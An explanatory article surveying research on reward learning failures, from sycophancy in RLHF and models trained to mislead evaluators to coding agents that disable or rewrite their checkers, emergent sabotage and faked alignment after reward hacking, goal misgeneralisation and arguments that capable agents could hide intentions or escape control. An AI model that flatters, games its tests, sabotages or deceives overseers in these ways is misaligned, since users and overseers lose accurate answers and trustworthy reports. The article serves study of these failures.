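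All five had been trained on human feedback, but so had nearly every other assistant, and these tests did not include the same models before that training. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a public set of human choices collected by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

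Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points, but an advantage this small is enough to decide between two otherwise equally good replies, and training can reinforce it on every prompt.

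When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they chose the highest-scoring of many replies, the answers were less truthful with this reward model than with a version whose input stated that the user wanted the truth.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, finds an even weaker preference for agreement and separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. It used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one.

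| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies most often agreed equally with the user. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose between replies while pretending to be the user, Chatbot Arena's visitors judged replies to their own questions, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to capture a range of values. Of the three groups, the Chatbot Arena visitors most clearly rewarded agreement with an invalid moral claim.

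A reward model could learn to favour agreement even from faultless labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if many claims in a dataset are valid, correctly rewarding agreement with them may still create a general association between agreement and reward. Suppose 80% of users' claims are valid, and labellers always prefer agreement with valid claims and correction of invalid ones. If the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of claim, it learns only that labellers prefer agreement 80% of the time. It then scores agreement about 1.4 higher than correction, even when the claim is invalid.

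Length can become a shortcut to reward in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite a 2023 project by Singhal and colleagues in which a language model trained with a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes wrote longer but worse answers.

The best-known failure in a product came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said several changes may have combined to cause this. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in tests before its release, including a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but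 none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

Sycophancy can also arise without human feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on reward from an automated judge. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony than when they played those values down. The team had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. Among values picked at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. Without any further training, putting a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models.

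### Wrong answers that persuade

Evaluators can easily spot agreement in a reply, but they can tell that a model has become better at defending wrong answers only if they know the answers are wrong. Wen and colleagues tested for this effect with real people and two tasks that have known answers. In one, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

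The team trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they automatically rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests per program.

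Then 35 people recruited online and ten students judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three set-ups. The table also shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
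|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests. Its wrong answers about stories used consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

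In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that much of this may come from the set-up. The reward models did not receive the story, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The language model received only the first few hundred tokens of the story, which by GPT-4o's estimate lacked the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When the language model lacks that information and the reward model cannot check the answer, training can teach little except how to sound right.

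Chandna and colleagues reran the general reward model's experiment with a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full story for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They had computing time for very few runs and did not repeat the human study, the other reward model's experiment or the programming task. In the original programming task, about a third of the problems were also missing part of their text.

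The two projects conflict less than their titles suggest. The flawed set-up is an extreme case of the partial view that Lang and colleagues describe, and, as expected from their theory, it made the language model more persuasive without making it more correct. Once the reward model was given the evidence, training on approval taught the language model to answer correctly. The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but the mechanism should return whenever a task is too long or too difficult for evaluators to check. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on ratings from users rather than paid annotators.

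### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Persuasive wording doesn't affect whether a checker accepts an answer, but the checker can still accept a wrong one. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites Rajan's audit of two public collections of coding tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors are systematic. The same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, so training keeps rewarding it.

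Zhang measured the damage in an experiment whose main analyses were fixed in advance. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks. One copy earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and scored both copies on new tasks with the larger kind of test set.

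The copy trained on the larger test sets finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, and according to the analysis, the true gap is unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. The gap is small, especially since the scoring used the same kind of tests that this copy had trained on. The weaker original tests did inflate the training reward by 8.37 points, with no matching gain on new tasks. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the larger set. Just under half were wrong, and the rest had failed for other reasons, such as faults in the larger test set.

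A model that can't edit files can exploit weak tests only by happening to write a wrong program that passes. A coding agent that can edit files may also be able to change the tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) present a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the checking code. It can find the right expression, or it can change the problem or the check so that anything passes. The researchers separately test the expression against the original problem to tell which it did.

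Two of the eight models trained directly on the checker's reward learned to exploit it. The other six improved at the real task, although the exploit was available to them throughout.

The researchers then added a stage that many developers use. They collected about 16,000 worked answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, kept those that the checker accepted, and trained the smaller models to imitate them before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the answers they kept were exploits. Most of the larger models then learned to exploit the checker during reinforcement learning, and two of them did so in more than 96% of final tests. Llama 3.1 8B almost never exploited it. Some models stopped using correct methods they had already learned.

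Filtering the examples with the checker did not help, because the exploits were wrong answers that the checker accepted. Imitation also influenced which exploit a model used. A model that had imitated o4-mini nearly always disabled the check, while one trained only on reward changed the problem.

### Does training create the exploit?

Zhang's evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly selects errors a model already makes. Wrong programs earned reward at a steady rate from the first steps of training. Before training, the models produced the same wrong outputs. Sampling 16 solutions per task before training let Zhang largely predict which tasks would reward wrong programs. Khalifa and colleagues, however, saw exploits spread from almost none of the answers to nearly all of them.

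Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, set these accounts side by side and start from a known result about training with a penalty on distance from the starting model. The best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the starting model, r is the checker's reward for answer y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the penalty. All accepted answers get the same boost, so the odds between any two of them stay as they were.

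Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and gives a rejected answer the other 60%. As training removes the rejected answers, the result approaches 75% correct and 25% wrong but accepted. Part of the dispute is about whether to measure the accepted wrong answers as a share of rewarded answers or of all answers. They are still a quarter of the rewarded answers, so the model seems to have simply inherited them, but they have risen from 10% to 25% of all answers, which looks like amplification.

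The rest depends on how training works, because real training rarely reaches this ideal policy and the same network weights produce the answers to every prompt. Accepting a wrong answer on one prompt makes the model more likely to give it on others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to do so.

Li and colleagues trained a tiny network to multiply single digits on 64 problems. The checker rewarded the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, the figure fell to 2.5% when every problem had a different wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one, it averaged 16.0%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a larger learning rate, the shared error grew in all ten runs. When each problem had its own copy of the model, sharing the wrong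 answer made almost no difference.

This could reconcile the two larger experiments. A wrong program that passes weak tests usually does so on only one task, while disabling the check works on all of them. Li and colleagues offer their result only as a hypothesis about why earlier studies disagree. A network with about 100,000 weights is also very different from a coding agent.

Training can reinforce only an answer that the model has produced at least once, so the two models that learned to exploit the checker from reward alone must have tried it occasionally. For a developer, though, an exploit in one answer in 10,000 is very different from the same exploit in almost every answer.

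The checker's own results can't show that this is happening. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) separate the share of answers that the checker accepts, p, from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the reward goes up by 30 points, but the share that is accepted and correct falls from 45% to 40%. They prove that no monitor using only the log of answers and rewards can distinguish this from a case where every accepted answer is right, and that no correction based on that log is guaranteed to remove wrong answers without also removing right ones. In their experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, until they added outside audits of some accepted answers.

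People who judge from a partial view face the same limit. In both cases, more feedback from the same source does not correct the error, so someone has to examine what that source leaves out.

### From gaming tests to other misconduct

An exploit matters more if learning it changes how the model behaves on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues found that models trained to exploit their number puzzle also cheated on ordinary coding problems, by writing answers that fit the visible tests but would fail others. Another language model classified which answers counted as cheating.

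An Anthropic study from 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that the effect could spread well beyond code. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to exploit tests, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. The model learned the exploits. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, pretend to be better aligned than it was, and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, although the training had not rewarded any of these other behaviours.

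The team then applied human-feedback training with ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like evaluations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it acted on its own over many steps. More varied safety training worked better, as did telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. When told this, the model still learned the exploits, but the other misconduct disappeared.

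In that last comparison, only the instructions changed, while the reward and the exploit stayed the same. The values a model acquires therefore depend on what the rewarded act means in context, as well as on the reward. A language model can interpret that meaning because of its pretraining, an ability an Atari agent lacks. The result may not apply to weak tests that accept honest mistakes because, as Zhang notes, the model wouldn't recognise those mistakes as cheating. Anthropic's study also doesn't show how often a model would discover the exploits unaided, since its model had been told about them beforehand.

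### The same model under different rewards

Comparing versions of one model reveals more about the effect of reward than comparing finished models from different companies, which also differ in their pretraining data, imitation stages and much else. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compares three pairs of models from OLMo 3, a family whose developers published checkpoints from several stages of training. In each pair, one model had finished DPO, a method that trains directly on comparisons between responses without a separate reward model, and the other had then also been trained with verifiable reward.

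The test took an ordinary request and added a checkable constraint, such as including exactly five numbers in the reply. A program checked the constraint, and strong language models rated from 1 to 10 how well the reply answered the request. In all three pairs, the later model met more constraints but answered the requests less well.

The program does not use the request when it scores a reply, so a reply that ignores the request can earn full reward. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another company's model, gave a substantial explanation when asked a question without a constraint, and the judges rated the reply 9.33. When the question came with the five-number rule, the model returned little more than five numbers and scored 2.00.

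OLMo 3's verifiable-reward stage also included other tasks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint checker. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained five model set-ups on that checker alone.

| Training | Constraints met | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Constraint checker only | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| Checker plus a limit based on the starting model | 34.64% | 4.59 |

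The last row shows CALIF, a method that measures how likely the starting model would have been to write the reply from the request alone. It also measures this for two of the starting model's own replies, one written with the constraint and one without. A reply that satisfies the checker earns a bonus if its likelihood falls between the two. A reply above this range earns nothing, because simply rewarding likelihood had led to repetitive text. CALIF preserved the quality of the answers but lost more than half of the gain in constraints met.

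The table gives strong evidence that the checker caused the drop in quality. It gives weaker evidence about whether training on approval would have done better, because no version was trained on human feedback for the same prompts. The quality scores also come from language models, which may share some biases with the preferences used to train them.

Wen and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. As a control, they trained models on true correctness instead of the approval-like reward. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. But for programming, both rewards came from programs. The approval-like reward used only the two easiest tests, while the correctness reward used them all, so the difference was how much of the answer was checked rather than whether a person checked it.

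Developers also commonly train one model on both rewards, and the order may matter. OLMo 3 lost some of its answer quality when it was trained with a checker after being trained on preferences. In Anthropic's study, training on human feedback came second and corrected the model's behaviour mainly in the kind of conversation the feedback covered.

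## What agents carry into new situations

When a trained policy runs in a new environment, its choices can show what it came to value. It may pursue the goal the reward was meant to encourage, or something that only coincided with that goal during training. It may also lose its skills, and then we can infer little about its goals from its behaviour.

### The coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. The paper's best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the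 right-hand end, next to a wall.

The trained agent reached the coin competently. The team then placed the coin at random in each level and ran the agent without further training. It still dodged the hazards and reached the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin.

The CoinRun agent's reward was correct in every training level, so its failure differs from the one in the *CoastRunners* boat race. The boat scored well by doing something its designers didn't want, while the CoinRun agent scores badly because it heads for something that earns no reward.

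A success rate can hide the problem because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent was trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the coin was moved, the agent still collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small lead may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

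More varied training levels largely solve the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced the original failure, then trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and that agent collected coins anywhere. The 2023 paper also reports success with an agent that kept learning in levels where the coins had been moved, without any information about reward there.

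### Which goal the agent picks up

For this failure to occur, training has to be varied enough to teach real skills, and some other goal has to fit the training reward about as well as the intended one. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt such a substitute when it depends on simpler features or offers more frequent success. They tried three more tasks:

- A mouse trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.
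- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward could not settle whether colour or shape mattered.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the team reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

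The keys resemble the stepping stones that Marklund and colleagues describe, where a learned reward function rewards a means to the goal. In this case, however, the reward program gave no reward for keys, so the preference for them must have formed in the policy.

Different parts of one agent can learn different goals. On 950 images from CoinRun, the critic in actor-critic agents predicted much more reward near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its prediction. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

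Calling any of this a "goal" requires a way to tell a wrong goal from a lost skill. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some possible reward, and the other is a mixture of policies with no particular aim. A policy that earns little reward in the new environment has misgeneralised its goal if, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

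In a small grid, a calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that a policy was goal-directed if it went to the goal's old position, and a 0.07 probability for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and soon becomes infeasible in larger environments.

### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the policy learned something else. A similar error can arise in a reward model before the policy has learned anything. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this error in simulated robots. Causal confusion means relying on a feature that accompanies what matters but doesn't cause it.

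Each reward model was fitted to 52,326 synthetic comparisons. The recorded behaviour came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. The table compares results for policies trained on the learned reward with results for policies trained on the true reward, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
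|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each reward model predicted a higher reward for the failing policy than for the successful one, so poor optimisation does not explain the gap. For feeding, the predictions were 277 for the failing policy and 124 for the successful one.

In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from in front, so the feeding robot's reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute distance. If the spoon is d centimetres in front of the mouth, the true reward behaves like −|d| and the learned one like −d. The two agree from d = 20 down to 0. Behind the head, at d = −20, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20, so the robot moves the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

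The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin because its reward model had learned a slight correlation between speed and reward in the recordings, and spinning produced speeds far outside the recorded range. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped this robot a great deal, but not the feeding robot, whose error concerned a relevant input.

In a separate feeding comparison, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, because it could feed the patient without tracking the food. A policy trained on a learned reward succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had the full information. Without the food information, the reward model could not distinguish a full spoon near the mouth from an empty one.

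These labels were fixed before the policies trained, so the experiments resemble the frozen reward models in Atari more than training with continued labelling. The failure also didn't occur in every task. For HalfCheetah, whose reward depends mostly on forward speed, the reward model was roughly right once it had 7,140 comparisons. Penalising unfamiliar behaviour to fix the problem made performance worse, because the agent exploited errors in the penalty too.

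### Two steps at which the goal can change

An agent trained on a correct environment reward can still learn the wrong goal, but only in the step from reward to policy. Human feedback adds an earlier step, from people's judgements to the reward model. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls an error in this earlier step reward confusion. Fixing it would not prevent errors in the later step, since a policy trained on a perfect learned reward can still learn the wrong goal.

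If the CoinRun agent were trained on human choices, and labellers saw only levels with the coin at the end, the reward model might learn to reward reaching the wall, and the policy might then learn just to move right. Showing labellers clips with the coin elsewhere could correct the reward model. The policy would still need to practise in such levels, because only there would telling the coin from the wall affect its reward.

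The errors also show up at different times. A robot arm that spins instead of reaching fails during training, where anyone watching can catch it. The CoinRun agent seems to work perfectly until the coin is moved. This is another case where policies with equal training scores behave differently in new situations.

### Reading a learned reward

Examining a reward model directly may reveal whether it has learned the wrong feature. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the output. They then tested their guesses about what the model had learned on hand-edited images.

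In one task, an agent crosses a grid to a goal block and earns a reward of 1 for covering it. The reward model received the images before and after each move. It depended mainly on the second image, and appeared to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was. This rule works in training because the agent hides the block by standing on it. When the researchers deleted the block, the model gave a reward close to 1 although the agent had not reached a goal. With two goal blocks, it gave almost 0 even when the agent covered one of them.

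Policies trained on this odd reward still did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, even in a new grid with two goals. The learned reward was around 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal still earned more than staying away from it. The learned reward would fail if the grid contained an object that deleted the goal blocks, because the agent would then earn reward for removing its own goals.

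In *Seaquest*, the reward model relied most on the score display, which changes at the moment a point is scored. In *Breakout*, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the model attended to the ball. When the team hid the *Seaquest* display, the predicted rewards became much noisier, but a policy trained on them still earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the display was visible. A policy trained on the true reward also earned less with the display hidden, 934 points instead of 1,746, so the reward model may not be responsible for the drop.

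Michaud and colleagues fitted these models to the true reward, not to human choices. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) includes similar maps for rewards learned from ranked recordings of play. In *Hero*, the map highlighted the character, an explosion and a wall that was still standing. In *Enduro*, the image with the highest predicted reward showed the player's car passing another.

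Inspecting a reward model can therefore show what it responds to, but it is a poor guide to what a policy will do, because a large change in the rewards can leave the best policy unchanged and a small one can alter it completely.

### Knowing what someone wants

An agent trained on environment reward might learn about people's preferences without any human feedback, if those preferences affect its reward. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) tests this in a small grid world. The agent earns reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking them back. The agent can press another button to switch on an electric fence, which scares the human away but reduces the agent's reward at every step. The best strategy is to switch on the fence just before the human gets angry.

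Wichers trained DQN agents in this world, then trained a classifier on 50 labelled examples to predict from an agent's internal activity whether the human was content. The table gives the classifier's AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen contented case above a randomly chosen discontented one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| What the classifier receives | AUC |
|---|---|
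| Activity in the agent's last hidden layer | 0.93 |
| The single most informative unit in that layer | 0.88 |
| The image of the grid | 0.80 |
| The last hidden layer of an agent that loses nothing when the human takes apples | 0.79 |
| A compressed version of the image | 0.60 |

The difference between 0.93 and 0.79 is the most informative result. Both agents had learned to process the same kind of image, but the human's mood was easy to read only from the activity of the agent that had something to lose.

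That agent represented what the human wanted and used this information to decide when to switch on an electric fence. Its reward gave it a reason to predict the human's anger, but no reason to prevent that anger for the human's sake. A classifier's success at detecting a preference therefore doesn't show whether the agent will serve that preference, or whether its choices depend on the signal the classifier detects.

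Wichers hoped to turn such a classifier into a reward and train the agent further on it. In a follow-up project, Wichers and three others tried the first step, building the classifier, in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*. The classifier had to predict whether a simulated human, shown as a monster, was attacking the agent or another character. With little labelled data, classifiers that used the agent's internal activity did no better than a network trained on the screen images, and the team dropped the approach.

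The negative result may mean that agents in richer worlds don't encode preferences in a usable way. It could also reflect the choice of label, since the agent's internal activity adds little information if the screen already shows clearly who is attacking whom. In both environments, "preference" meant a simple state of a scripted character, which is very different from what real people want.

### Does an agent come to want reward?

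In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022, posted as TurnTrout), Alex Turner argues that training is unlikely to produce agents for which reward is the main goal, although researchers often describe trained agents as trying to maximise it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

The argument rests on how reward enters the learning algorithm. In REINFORCE, the weights θ change after an action a in state s by

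$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where G is the return that followed and α sets the size of the change. The return only scales the update, and nothing in the formula gives the policy a concept of reward or a wish for it.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button to give reward whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward updates the robot, strengthening whatever led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot works out that pressing the button causes these updates. If the robot cares about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

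Turner answers several objections in the essay, including that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want it. Turner replies that training selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction, yet people do not mainly care about how many descendants they have.

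Another objection is based on proofs that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the most reward. Turner answers that these proofs need conditions, such as thorough exploration, that real agents don't meet. A person doesn't travel to the other side of the world for a drug they have never tried, however rewarding it would be. But if the robot pressed the button by chance early in training, the update would make it press the button again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

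A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy directly without learning to predict the results of actions. Turner expects the main lessons to carry over to agents that plan, but thinks the set-up will affect which values form. The essay does not analyse language models trained on text before reinforcement learning.

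One of the first commenters on the forum agreed that such policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but doubted the particular departures from reward that Turner describes, pointing out that deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to look for policies that get a lot of reward. They disagree about how close a thorough search for high reward will come to a policy that pursues reward itself.

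The CoinRun agents were trained with PPO and ended up seeking the end of the level, which fits Turner's account. But an agent that sought reward and wrongly predicted it would be there would have behaved in much the same way. The test with the permeable wall counts slightly against this second explanation, because the actor kept walking past the point where its own critic predicted the most reward.

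The language models that disabled their checkers chose reward over completing the task, as Turner's reward optimiser would. They might have disabled the checkers to get the reward, or because they had acquired a habit of disabling checks. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving the models a check that no longer affects the reward.

### Reward from consequences

What agents come to value matters more if developers rely less on human judgement. Silver and Sutton (2025) recommend this change in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that human raters usually judge an action before anyone knows its consequences, so an agent trained on these judgements can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. To go beyond human knowledge, the agent needs grounded reward, which comes from the effects of its actions.

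Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics. It started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Grounded reward can still come from people. Someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted gives grounded feedback, while an expert who rates the recipe does not. Feedback is grounded when it is based on the consequences of an action, so this distinction differs from the usual one between people and programs.

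Maximising a single signal, such as steps walked, would not give users an assistant they could direct. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward function that users can steer. A neural network receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. If the user asks to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network. With φ for the network's weights, the plan has two levels:

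$$\pi_\varphi = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\varphi(x_t)\right], \qquad \max_\varphi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{user satisfaction with } \pi_\varphi\right]$$

Here xₜ is the record of signals and conversation at time t. The agent learns from many measurements, and a small amount of human feedback determines which measurements count. Silver and Sutton expect this to let the system find and correct misalignment as it learns.

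They also suggest giving agents a world model, which predicts the effects of possible actions, including the reward. Turner's essay on reward excludes agents that plan with predicted reward.

### Why Byrnes expects callous agents

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning agents that plan and learn by reinforcement, agrees that learning from experience will produce very capable systems but argues that the proposed reward would make them dangerous. A powerful agent rewarded for a user's fitness readings might do best by forcing the user to exercise. Other measurements have their own loopholes, and he thinks every combination the network could choose would lead a capable enough agent to behave badly, so letting users steer among those combinations would not help.

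Goal misgeneralisation adds a separate problem. A planning agent evaluates new ideas with its learned estimate of value, which is least reliable for plans unlike any it has tried. The reward corrects that estimate only after the agent acts, which is too late if the plan was to escape control or edit the reward.

Byrnes argues that an agent rewarded for heart rates and exam results would be callous, because it could know what people want without caring about it. A hunter may likewise understand an animal's fear and use that knowledge to kill it. Most people have social drives that make them care about others' wellbeing, and Byrnes thinks these drives are part of the brain's reward function. The agent would have no such drives. It would learn that people respond well to kindness and shut down agents that alarm them, so it would act kindly for as long as that brought it reward.

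Byrnes does not make the same prediction for today's language models, which learn most of their behaviour by imitating human text and so take on some human kindness. He thinks a reward function that produces both great ability and real compassion probably exists, but that nobody has found one. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger, but it would also sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

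### Which premises have evidence behind them

Some evidence supports the claim that human judgement sets a ceiling when raters can't see the consequences. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training on approval made answers more persuasive but not more correct, although the set-up exaggerated the effect. The *Bowling* agents that outplayed their trainers don't clearly contradict the claim, because those trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell before giving feedback. Much of their feedback was therefore what Silver and Sutton call grounded.

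AlphaProof shows that grounded reward can help an agent improve well beyond the human examples it started with, in a field where a program can check every step. Health and education have no such checker, and even in coding, some wrong programs pass their tests.

Experiments on parts of the plan to steer reward with user feedback have had mixed results. Continued labelling corrected exploits in the Atari games, but reward from users' ratings weakened GPT-4o's restraints on flattery. Silver and Sutton's design makes user satisfaction the top-level goal, so an agent that can influence that satisfaction could exploit it too.

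Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated both reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, which supports Byrnes's view. The agent with the electric fence illustrates his claim about callousness on a small scale, since it learned to predict a human's anger and used the prediction only to protect its apples. However, it had no way to deceive anyone, and its designer had built a world in which scaring the human was the best strategy.

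Byrnes also claims that a capable agent trained this way would hide its intentions, but this is much harder to test. He expects ordinary debugging to keep working until agents can plan around it, so years of well-behaved products would not be evidence against this claim. His milder view of language models also has limits, since Anthropic's study of exploited tests found sabotage in a model that had first learned from human text.

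Silver is now pursuing the approach at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a system that will learn everything from its own experience, with no pre-training. Such an agent would not have learned to imitate people, and Byrnes credits that imitation for the kindness of language models.
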